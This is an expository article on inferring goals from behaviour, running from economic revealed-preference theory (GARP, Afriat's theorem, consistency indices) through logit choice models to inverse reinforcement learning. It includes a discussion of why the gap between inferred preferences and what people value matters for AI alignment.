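# Inferring Goals from Observed Behaviour, and How Inferred Goals Relate to What People Value

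## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, and the observer may have a record of one choice or several million. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1930s under the name "revealed preference". Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2000 and call it "inverse reinforcement learning". Psychologists study how ordinary people infer goals, which they do constantly and mostly without noticing. A harder question is how closely an inferred goal matches what the person values.

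A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A woman walking home from work can take a short street that passes a bakery or another street that takes ten minutes longer. An observer sees only which street she takes and wants to infer her goal.

Suppose a woman takes the longer of two streets, adding ten minutes to her walk. To infer her goal from that choice, an observer has to assume something about how her goals lead to her choices, for instance that she knows both streets and takes whichever suits her better. On that assumption, the longer street must offer her something worth the extra ten minutes, perhaps exercise or quiet. Every inference of this kind has three parts: the observed choices, an assumed link from goals to choices, and the inferred goal. The link often seems so natural that nobody mentions it.

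Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, describe an observer who infers goals by inverting a model of planning, the process by which intentions cause behaviour. The visual system, on one account of vision, similarly works back from an image to the scene that produced it. The paper begins by linking intentions to behaviour through what philosophers and psychologists call the principle of rationality: agents tend to achieve their desires as well as they can, given their beliefs.

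### Changing the link changes the goal

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the link. The observer considers three goals. The woman may simply want to be home soon. She may enjoy a longer walk. Or she may want to give up pastries, while also liking to be home soon. Before the observer sees anything, the three seem equally likely. After she takes the longer street, the observer applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

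P(goal | longer street) ∝ P(longer street | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(goal) is one third for each goal. The middle term expresses the link as the probability that a woman with a given goal would take the longer street. A common way to calculate it is to assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

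If β = 2 and ten minutes is worth one unit, a woman who only wants to be home loses one unit by taking the longer street, which she does with probability e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or about 12%. A woman who enjoys the walk gains one unit and takes the longer street about 88% of the time.

If the woman who wants to give up pastries has no trouble resisting them, she behaves like someone who just wants to be home, and takes the longer street 12% of the time. But she may know that she would go into the bakery if she passed it. If eating a pastry makes her two units worse off by her own standards, the longer street is better by one unit, and she takes it 88% of the time. She may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that roadworks have closed the short street, in which case she takes the longer one whatever her goal is.

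The table gives the probability of each goal, to the nearest per cent, after the observer has seen her take the longer street once.

| Assumed link | Wants to be home soon | Enjoys the longer walk | Wants to give up pastries |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows both streets and resists pastries easily | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| She knows both streets and foresees that she would give in | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| She believes the short street is closed | 33% | 33% | 33% |

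The walk is the same in every row. An observer who assumes she has easy self-control concludes that she likes walking. An observer who allows for temptation cannot tell whether she likes walking or wants to avoid cake. If she thinks the short street is closed, her route carries no information about her goal. Watching her on more evenings would do little to settle which row is right, since she would keep taking the longer street whether she liked walking, was avoiding cake or wrongly believed the short street was closed.

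*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a map much like this one. A character reaches a vegetarian café by a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop. Perhaps she prefers the café and expects that she would give in to temptation if she passed the doughnut shop. Or she may have preferred a noodle shop on the longer route, headed there without knowing it had closed, and settled for the café.

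Besides temptation and ignorance, explanations of behaviour can vary in what they assume about the structure of a person's goals. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns, and runs back. If the observer assumes that she has one fixed goal, they can only treat the turn as noise. If they assume that she can make stops on the way to her destination, she may have just posted a letter. If they assume that goals can change midway, she may have changed her mind about where she was going.

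### Preferences, rewards, beliefs and values

A preference ranks one option above another for some agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. "She prefers the longer street to the shorter one" expresses a preference. "The longer street is better" does not, because it doesn't say who ranks the street higher, and neither does "she likes the longer street", because it doesn't compare the street with anything. A utility function represents a set of preferences by assigning higher numbers to more preferred options. Assigning 3 to the longer street and 1 to the shorter one means that she prefers the longer street, and assigning 5 and 4 would express the same ranking.

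A route home can pass for a single choice, but most behaviour unfolds in steps, and each step changes what the agent can do next. For this researchers use a reward function, r(s, a), which assigns a number to each combination of a state s (where she is, what time it is, whether the bakery is open) and an action a (turn left, go in, walk on). The model treats her as maximising the expected value of a sum in which later rewards count for less:

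r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 73% as much as the same reward now. Her policy is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "At the corner, take the longer street" is part of a policy. A patient observer could write down much of her policy by watching her, with no theory of what she wants, but would have to infer her reward function.

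A belief is what an agent takes to be true or likely, and models usually represent it as a probability for each way the world might be. Inferring a goal from behaviour involves beliefs because people with the same goal act differently when they believe different things. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) uses a test case from cognitive science in which a student chooses between food trucks, one of which may be hidden behind a wall. Suppose the student walks round the wall, looks, and comes back to a truck that was already in plain view. An observer who considers the student's beliefs can conclude that the student was hoping for a different truck, whereas the detour would otherwise seem pointless.

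A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person because of what she chose when she had other options. A stated preference is one that she reports when asked. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares the two as ways for a person to tell an AI system what she wants. Her values are what she would stand by as important, and they may differ from both what she chooses and what she says. The woman may take the longer street every evening and tell a colleague that she would rather be home sooner, but care most about her health. Her health explains the route, but an observer could not tell this from her choice or her remark. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) sensibly treats preference judgements as evidence about values but not as interchangeable with them, because choices made in a particular context do not show everything a person values.

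One influential view, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, rules out such gaps by defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, a revealed preference cannot be wrong about what the woman wants, because what she wants is defined by what she chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, and economists and psychologists now usually treat preferences as mental. Samuelson's definition is attractive because choices, unlike mental evaluations, can be observed. It also suits the part of economics that tests whether a set of choices is consistent with any ranking. But it cannot describe the many people who keep choosing what they wish they did not choose.

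### Predicting a person and serving her

An observer may want to predict what the woman will do next or to help her. The inference has to meet different requirements for each purpose.

We can often predict behaviour without inferring a goal. If a woman has taken the longer of two streets every weekday for a month, she will probably take it on Tuesday. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning literature, describes whole branches of both fields that summarise behaviour without trying to infer preferences. Inferring a goal becomes useful when circumstances change. If the bakery on the shorter street closes, a woman who was avoiding pastries should switch to that street, and one who likes the longer walk should keep taking it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been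 among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past data alone are a poor guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists who estimate what car owners want can simulate the effects of a tax rate that the country has never had.

To help someone, an observer needs more than accurate predictions of her behaviour. Suppose the observer sees the woman take the short street every evening and buy a pastry at the bakery. In one model, she strongly likes pastries; in another, she wants to give them up but fails each time she passes the door. Both models predict her evenings equally well. But a household assistant, human or software, that orders her groceries would buy pastries if it relied on the first model and none if it relied on the second. Evans and colleagues make the same point with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. A model that predicts this person's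 behaviour well might still fail to identify what they value.

A forecaster doesn't need to separate what she wants from the ways she falls short of it, as long as the two together predict her behaviour correctly. An assistant acting for her does, because it should help her get what she wants without repeating her mistakes. The assistant's errors are also harder to notice. A forecaster can see that a prediction was wrong when she turns up on the other street, but if the assistant wrongly infers that she wants the pastries, she still eats them, and the record of her behaviour seems to show that the assistant was right.

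Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that decides which items to show a user, often treat the two purposes as one. In many papers, they try to find the item the user is most likely to engage with and presume that the user also finds it most rewarding (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). This is understandable, because a company can count clicks but has no comparable measure of what its users would stand by. The presumption may do little harm to people who are content with their habits, but it is wrong for the smoker and for anyone whose habits are partly a matter of temptation.

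### Who does this work, and why AI alignment took it up

Economists mostly want to predict the effects of policies and to judge whether people would be better off under them. The second aim goes beyond prediction. Psychologists want to explain how people read one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model this everyday skill as probabilistic inference about the mental states behind an action. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* notes that people can revise their view of what somebody wants or believes after seeing a single action.

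Machine learning researchers at first had a practical reason for inferring goals from behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a reward. This works well when the reward is obvious, as in chess, where it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward is hard to specify for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a suitable reward function from examples of people doing the task. A program can then train on that reward in situations the examples did not cover.

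Zhi-Xuan and colleagues define AI alignment as the technical project of ensuring that an AI system acts reliably in accordance with the values of one or more humans. Alignment is a case of serving people, so alignment researchers face the more demanding version of the problem. Evans and colleagues argue that it is desirable for AI systems to infer people's preferences, because people will want to delegate some of their choices to these systems but find it hard to specify their preferences formally in complicated domains. "Values" is also an imprecise term to use in designing a machine, while preferences came with a body of mathematics from economics and statistics, and reinforcement learning already used rewards.

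The convenience has reduced clarity. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in place of values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise argues that researchers rarely address the difference explicitly, and that a deep moral commitment and a passing taste can count the same as feedback. The percentages should be read with some caution. Smart and colleagues sampled papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works, all from research that trains AI systems on human preference judgements, so a heavy reliance on preferences is partly to be expected. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, compared with about 86% on whether it treated values as preferences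 or as principles, which makes the 82% figure more reliable than the 79%.

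## Revealed preference: from choices to a utility function

Economists used to explain what people buy by assuming that buyers maximise utility, which nobody could measure. In 1938, Samuelson proposed a change because he wanted a theory of demand that used only prices and purchases. Prices and a buyer's budget determine which baskets of goods she can afford, and her purchase reveals only that she prefers the basket she chose to the others she could afford. If she buys bread because she can afford nothing else, her purchase doesn't reveal a preference for bread over other goods.

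Suppose an observer keeps a record of her shopping trips. On trip i the prices are pᵢ and she buys basket xᵢ. The cost of any basket x at those prices, written pᵢ · x, is the price of each good times its quantity, added up. Basket xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to basket xⱼ if

pᵢ · xᵢ ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ

which means that on trip i she could have had xⱼ for the same money or less.

### The three axioms

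Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if one basket is directly revealed preferred to a different one, the second is not also directly revealed preferred to the first.

Suppose a buyer shops twice for bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and she buys two loaves and four cheeses, or (2, 4). On Friday the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2). The table shows these purchases, then the case where she buys each basket on the other day.

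| Case | Prices (bread, cheese) | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Monday | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Original, Friday | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Swapped, Monday | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |
| Swapped, Friday | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | 8 | 10 |

In the original case she spent 10 on Monday and turned down a basket that cost 8, so (2, 4) is revealed preferred to (4, 2). Her Friday choice revealed the opposite preference. No ranking can place each basket above the other, so she violated the weak axiom. In the swapped case there is no contradiction, because she spent 8 on each trip and the other basket would have cost 10, so neither purchase revealed a preference between the two.

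The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so with three or more goods a buyer's preferences can form a cycle without violating it. Suppose she has 2 to spend on a drink each day. On the first day she buys tea at 2, when coffee costs 1 and juice costs 3. On the second she buys coffee at 2, when juice costs 1 and tea costs 3. On the third she buys juice at 2, when tea costs 1 and coffee costs 3. Her choices reveal that she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, published in 1950, rules out such cycles by linking comparisons into chains. If tea is revealed preferred to coffee and coffee to juice, then tea counts as revealed preferred to juice.

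The strong axiom is slightly too strict because it doesn't allow for indifference. If bread and cheese both cost 1, a buyer with 6 to spend might take (2, 4) one week and (4, 2) the next because she likes them equally. The generalised axiom, usually called GARP, permits both choices. Hal Varian formulated it in 1982. It requires that if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, directly or through a chain, then xᵢ must have cost at least as much as xⱼ on the trip when she bought xⱼ. The purchases in the original bread and cheese example still violate GARP, because on each trip the basket she turned down was strictly cheaper than the one she bought.

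### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits some sensible utility function exactly when it passes what is now called the generalised axiom. "Sensible" has to exclude a function that assigns every basket the same number, because any behaviour would maximise it. Crawford and Tian (2026) state the theorem in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* for a function that is continuous, rises as the buyer gets more, and is concave, which roughly means that further helpings never add more than earlier ones.

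Both conditions are also equivalent to a third, which a computer can check. There must be a number Uᵢ for each trip and a positive number λᵢ for each trip such that, for every pair of trips,

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here Uᵢ is the utility of the basket bought on trip i, and λⱼ is what an extra unit of money would have been worth to her on trip j. The inequality limits how much better basket i can be than basket j. If basket i would have cost 2 more on trip j, its utility can be higher by at most 2λⱼ. If it would have cost 2 less, its utility must be lower by at least 2λⱼ, since otherwise she should have bought it.

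For the original purchases of bread and cheese, the inequalities are

U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. For the swapped purchases the minus signs become plus signs, and U₁ = U₂ = 8 with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 will do. Afriat's proof then builds a utility function out of these numbers by taking, for any basket x, the smallest of the limits Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ · (x − xⱼ). With b loaves and c cheeses, this comes to

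u(b, c) = the smaller of b + 2c and 2b + c

On Monday she has 8 to spend, so b + 2c cannot exceed 8, and neither can her utility. The basket (4, 2) gives her a utility of 8, so it is a best choice. The same reasoning applies to Friday.

Samuelson had set out to do without utility, but Afriat's theorem showed how an observer can construct a utility function from receipts. The theorem guarantees only that at least one function fits. The swapped purchases maximise b × c as well as the function from Afriat's proof, but the two functions can rank baskets she never bought differently. For example, the function from Afriat's proof gives eight loaves and no cheese the same value as (4, 2), while b × c gives them a value of zero.

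### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

A single slip in a hundred purchases fails the generalised axiom as surely as choosing by lottery would. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed an index that measures how serious the inconsistencies are. It also goes by the name of critical cost efficiency index. The observer picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts xᵢ as revealed preferred to xⱼ only if

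e × pᵢ · xᵢ ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ

so that a rejected basket counts only if it was cheaper by a large enough margin. Lowering e throws out comparisons, beginning with the closest ones. The index is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons pass the generalised axiom, or the limit as e approaches that point.

For the original bread and cheese purchases, the rejected basket cost 8 out of a budget of 10 each time. At any e above 0.8, both comparisons still count and contradict each other. At 0.8 each becomes a tie, which the generalised axiom allows, so the index is 0.8. Economists interpret this as wasted money. On Monday she paid 10 for one basket when she could have paid 8 for the other, which her choice on Friday implies she prefers, so she wasted up to a fifth of her budget. A trader could collect the waste by buying each basket on the day it costs 8 and selling it to her on the day she pays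 10 for it.

One large inconsistency can lower the index more than many small ones. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also equal 1 when the generalised axiom fails, if one of the comparisons is an exact tie. Suppose bread and cheese both cost 1 on Monday and she buys (2, 4), and on Friday she buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) as before. Monday's two baskets both cost 6, and Friday's choice shows that she strictly prefers (4, 2), so she has violated the axiom. But any e below 1 removes Monday's comparison, and the contradiction with it, so the index is still 1.

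### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested the consistency of people's choices in an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, each person divided points between a blue account and a red account by picking a position on a sloping line. The slope, which changed at random from round to round, set the price of blue points in terms of red ones. The computer then selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the researchers paid each person for one randomly chosen round, at four points to the euro.

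The average index was 0.881. About 45% of people scored above 0.95, Varian's suggested threshold for calling someone close enough to a utility maximiser, and 22.8% had no violations. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random along each line. These averaged 0.659, which puts the Dutch average about two thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. People aged 16 to 34 averaged 0.920, compared with 0.843 for those over 65. More educated and richer people also tended to be more consistent.

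Among households of similar income, education and family structure, a consistency score one standard deviation higher on this rather artificial task was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The association remained when Choi and colleagues controlled for income in earlier years. They interpret it as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. However, it is only a correlation, since nobody varied people's consistency to test its effect on their wealth.

 

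Other laboratory results are broadly similar. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists averages from comparable experiments on people, from 0.881 to 0.980 for choices about risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for choices about sharing money. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people made 50 choices each among three assets. Only 20 people (13%) were perfectly consistent, but more than two thirds scored above 0.9.

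Dembo and colleagues also tested a stricter theory, expected utility, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. Nobody fitted it perfectly, and only 28.6% scored above 0.9. One asset paid out with a known probability of one third, while the other two had unknown probabilities adding up to two thirds. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may hold more of the known asset than of either unknown one, even when an unknown one is cheaper. Under expected utility, such choices across two budgets can imply that each unknown probability is below one third, which is impossible. The choices can still satisfy the generalised axiom, because neither portfolio was affordable when the person chose the other.

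Results from real shopping vary far more. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) used barcode records from 1,664 Danish households, which shopped on about 129 days each in 2015. The average index was 0.51, and they conclude that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget. Two earlier studies of grocery purchases found averages of 0.97 and 0.99, but they totalled purchases by month and had about 25 observations per household, which left fewer chances to catch an inconsistency.

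There are reasons to doubt the figure of one half. The records include a shop's price for a product only on days when the household bought it, so about 98% of the prices were missing. Crawford and Pless filled the gaps with random draws from the prices recorded for the same product. Their model also assumes that a household ranks baskets the same way every day, so a household that buys soap on Monday and paper towels on Tuesday, because it now has soap, can count as inconsistent. They reply that households reporting more stress and anxiety scored higher, and that an artefact of the data would not vary with people's feelings. But anxious people may also shop differently, for instance by buying the same few things each time, which could raise their scores without improving their decisions.

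Crawford and Pless acknowledge that a violation can mean either that the buyer has stable preferences and made a mistake, or that she chose perfectly and her preferences changed between purchases. We cannot tell which from prices and purchases alone.

### Random utility and the logit formula

An observer can model departures from consistency instead of counting them. In a random utility model, the utility of option a on a given occasion is v(a) + ε(a), where v(a) is a stable value and ε(a) is a random term that the observer cannot see. The person chooses the option with the highest utility, so she may choose differently on two occasions that look identical.

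The most widely used version assumes that the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which a value falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−βt)). A larger β means less noise. The choice probabilities follow in a few steps.

Multiplying every utility by β does not change which is highest, so write w(a) = βv(a) and let the noise have the standard form, with probability exp(−e^(−t)) of falling below t and density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)). Suppose the noise on option a happens to equal t. Option a then beats option b if the noise on b is below t + w(a) − w(b), which has probability

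exp(−e^(−t) × e^(w(b) − w(a)))

Multiplying these probabilities for all the rivals of a, and then by the density of t, gives

e^(−t) × exp(−S e^(−t)), where S is the sum of e^(w(b) − w(a)) over all options b, including a itself

To cover every possible t, integrate this expression. Substituting z = e^(−t) turns it into the integral of e^(−Sz) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by e^(w(a)) gives the logit formula:

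P(a) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ exp(βv(b)), with the sum over all options b

The example of the two streets relied on this noisy rationality. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same formula to choices that unfold over time.

Noise gives the observer something that perfectly consistent choices do not, which is information about how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. With two options, the formula implies

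log(P(a) / P(b)) = β(v(a) − v(b))

If a woman takes the longer street on 88% of evenings, the left side is about 2. The observer still cannot tell whether the longer street is better by one unit and β is 2, or better by two units and β is 1.

The formula also implies that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available, which is often false. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the town adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the logit formula predicts that a third will drive and a third will take each bus. In practice, the bus passengers would divide between the two buses and the drivers would keep driving.

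In this example the formula fails because it treats the town as one commuter. If half the people always prefer driving and the other half always prefer the bus, each person chooses consistently. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) finds something similar in experiments on food choice and on judging how similar images are. It tests a broad class of models, including the logit, in which each option has a single value and choice probabilities depend only on those values. The pooled data appeared to violate these models substantially, but the violations largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between people.

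The random term in the formula may stand for a slip, a passing mood or a reason the observer did not record, and the formula does not specify which. Choi and colleagues use the formula to simulate people who choose with varying precision, and they describe the noise both as error and as a shock to preferences. Unlike a forecaster, a helper needs to distinguish the two in order to correct a slip but respect a change of taste.

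### What passing the test proves

Passing the generalised axiom may prove very little if the budgets gave the buyer few chances to fail. In the bread and cheese example, suppose she has 10 to spend on each trip and picks a point at random along each budget line. She contradicts herself only if Monday's basket was affordable on Friday and Friday's was affordable on Monday. Each of these has a probability of one third, so she fails only one time in nine. If she had 30 to spend on Friday, she could not fail, because any basket that used up Friday's money would have been too expensive on Monday. Contradictions are possible only when budget lines cross, and they become likely only when many lines cross far from their ends.

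Adding goods makes the test easier to pass, even though it makes choosing harder. Crawford and Tian give an example with two goods in which about 82% of all possible pairs of choices pass, and adding a third good raises this to about 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of shopping trips, the share of possible behaviour that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A contradiction requires the buyer to concentrate her spending on particular goods that are relatively cheap on another trip, and few of the possible ways to divide a budget among many goods do that. With ten trips and prices that vary as they do in American grocery data, more than 90% of possible behaviour passes once there are nine goods. Even with 50 trips, 95% passes once there are 20 goods.

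The Dutch experiment avoided this problem by using two goods and 25 budget lines that often crossed, and all the simulated random choosers failed. According to Crawford and Tian, about 60% of random behaviour would pass with 20 goods and budgets drawn in the same way. The low Danish scores are consistent with their theorem, even though the households could choose among thousands of products, because the theorem gives equal weight to all divisions of a budget. Most of those divisions spread the money thinly over every product, whereas a Danish shopping trip involved about eight.

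Choices that pass a demanding test could have come from maximising a utility function, but the person may have been doing something else. Suppose a buyer always spends half her money on bread and half on cheese, to save thinking. With 8 to spend, she makes the swapped purchases, taking (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) when the prices reverse. She will always look as if she were maximising b × c. Choi and colleagues note that people may adopt simple rules to cope with a complicated problem, and that the preferences they reveal then need not be their true ones. Some language models also pass. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, the GPT and DeepSeek models tested in 2025 averaged 1.000 on choices about risk, higher than any of the human averages.

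Consistency also does not show that the choices are good for the person making them, an objection Amartya Sen pressed from the 1970s on. The daily smoker who wishes to quit can have an index of 1. The test also does not account for when people spend. Crawford and Pless describe a shopper who buys two units of each good when everything costs 2 and one unit of each when everything costs 1. She passes, although she could have saved money by buying the larger basket at the lower prices. She may have had a reason, such as a holiday dinner, but she would pass without one.

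A clearer case in the Dutch experiment is a person who puts every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds. Her choices are perfectly consistent, since she acts as if only blue points mattered. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points were more expensive, she could have had more points at the same odds by choosing red. Only 29 of the 1,182 people did something close to this. To catch milder forms of the same mistake, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped, and the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They could do this because they had set the odds and knew that colour should not matter to anyone who wanted more money.

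## Inverse reinforcement learning: from sequences of actions to a reward function

Unlike a single purchase, a drive across town is a sequence of choices, and an early turn may make sense only because of where it leads. In 1964, Rudolf Kálmán first posed the problem of inferring the goal behind such a sequence, for engineering control systems. As Rawat and Rust describe, economists took up the problem in the 1980s and computer scientists over a decade later, and the two groups arrived at nearly the same equations.

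### Markov decision processes and Bellman's equation

Both groups describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. If yesterday's pastry affects today's choice, the observer has to include "had a pastry yesterday" in the state.

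The value of a state, V(s), is the largest expected discounted total of rewards that the agent can collect from there on. Bellman's equation, which Richard Bellman published in the 1950s, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], with the sum over all next states s′

Researchers write Q(s, a) for the expression in brackets, which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a woman walking home can take a short street or a long one. The short street has a reward of −1 and leads to a slow crossing with a reward of −3, while the long street has a reward of −2 and leads straight home. With γ = 0.9, Q is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7 for the short street and −2 for the long one, so she takes the long street although its immediate reward is lower.

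A computer can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a tenth takes at most 22 passes when γ = 0.9 and about 230 when γ = 0.99.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy or a record of behaviour. The early methods also take the states, actions and transition probabilities as given.

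### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that the observer knows the whole policy π. For any candidate reward, the observer can compute V^π(s), the value of following π from state s. The policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would:

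Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), for every state s and action a

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from Bellman's equation. The reward for the current state drops out because the agent collects it whatever she does next.

V^π is a linear function of the rewards, so the conditions are linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can therefore search the rewards that satisfy them. The observer still needs a rule for choosing among those rewards, since even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities. Ng and Russell choose the reward that maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. They also penalise large rewards and cap the size of each one, because otherwise multiplying every reward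 by ten would widen every gap tenfold.

For a woman who always takes the long street, the inequalities require only that the long street be at least as rewarding as the short one. With a cap of 1 and a small penalty, the programme returns +1 for the long street and −1 for the short one. Her behaviour determines only the order of these numbers, since the cap sets their sizes. The method also treats every observed choice as optimal, so if she takes the short street one evening in five, it implies that she values the two streets equally.

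### Matching what the expert accumulates

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to teach machines tasks such as driving. A driver trades off speed, distance from the car ahead, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could write down the right weight for each.

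They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s), where the observer knows the features φ(s) but not the weights w. The expected discounted reward of a policy is then w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates. Two policies that accumulate the same features are equally good whatever the weights are. A machine that matches the expert's features therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if nobody knows what that standard is. The algorithm works as follows:

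1. Average the discounted features over the expert's demonstrations, and compute the features of an arbitrary starting policy.
2. Find the weights, of total length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

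The algorithm outputs a collection of policies. The machine can match the expert's features to within ε by choosing one of these policies at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and they calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, about 12,000 demonstrations guarantee with 95% confidence that the machine's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most a tenth of the largest possible total. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer demonstrations are often enough.

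The algorithm may never find the weights of the expert's reward function. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what the driver cares about, though not for someone who only wants a machine that drives well.

### Probabilities in place of a single best action

Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that margin-based methods assume the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives under one reward function. Real demonstrators are sometimes erratic, and the list of features always leaves out something they care about. Probabilistic methods allow for both the erratic behaviour and the missing features.

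Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, extends the calculation with three possible goals to whole reward functions. The observer assigns each reward function a prior probability. For each candidate, the computer solves Bellman's equation for Q. The method assumes noisy rationality, so the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Multiplying the prior by these probabilities for all the observed actions gives the candidate's relative plausibility. There are too many candidates to list, so the computer repeatedly makes small random changes to the reward function, accepting or rejecting each one by a rule that makes it visit reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. The spread of the resulting sample shows how much uncertainty remains.

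According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the earlier linear programme also implicitly assumes a prior that favours zero reward in most states, and that its answer is the single most probable reward under that prior.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and refined in 2010, also matches features. Many policies may match, so the method selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the sum of −P ln P over the possible choices. A choice between two streets has an entropy of 0.69 if both are equally likely, 0.50 if the split is 80:20, and zero if the choice is certain. Selecting the policy with the highest entropy assumes as little as possible about the person beyond the features she accumulates.

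The solution has a simple form. If actions have certain outcomes and rewards are not discounted, the probability of a whole route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. To find the weights, the computer repeats three steps. It first works backwards from later states to earlier ones, solving a "soft" version of Bellman's equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), with the sum over all actions a

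The probability of action a is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Next the computer works forwards to find how much of each feature this policy accumulates on average. It raises the weights of features that the expert accumulates more of than the policy does, lowers the weights of those the expert accumulates less of, and repeats the process. When the policy's average totals match the expert's, the weights also make the observed behaviour most probable.

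The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole paths, including randomness from the environment, so it was biased towards risky actions when outcomes were uncertain. The 2010 version counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

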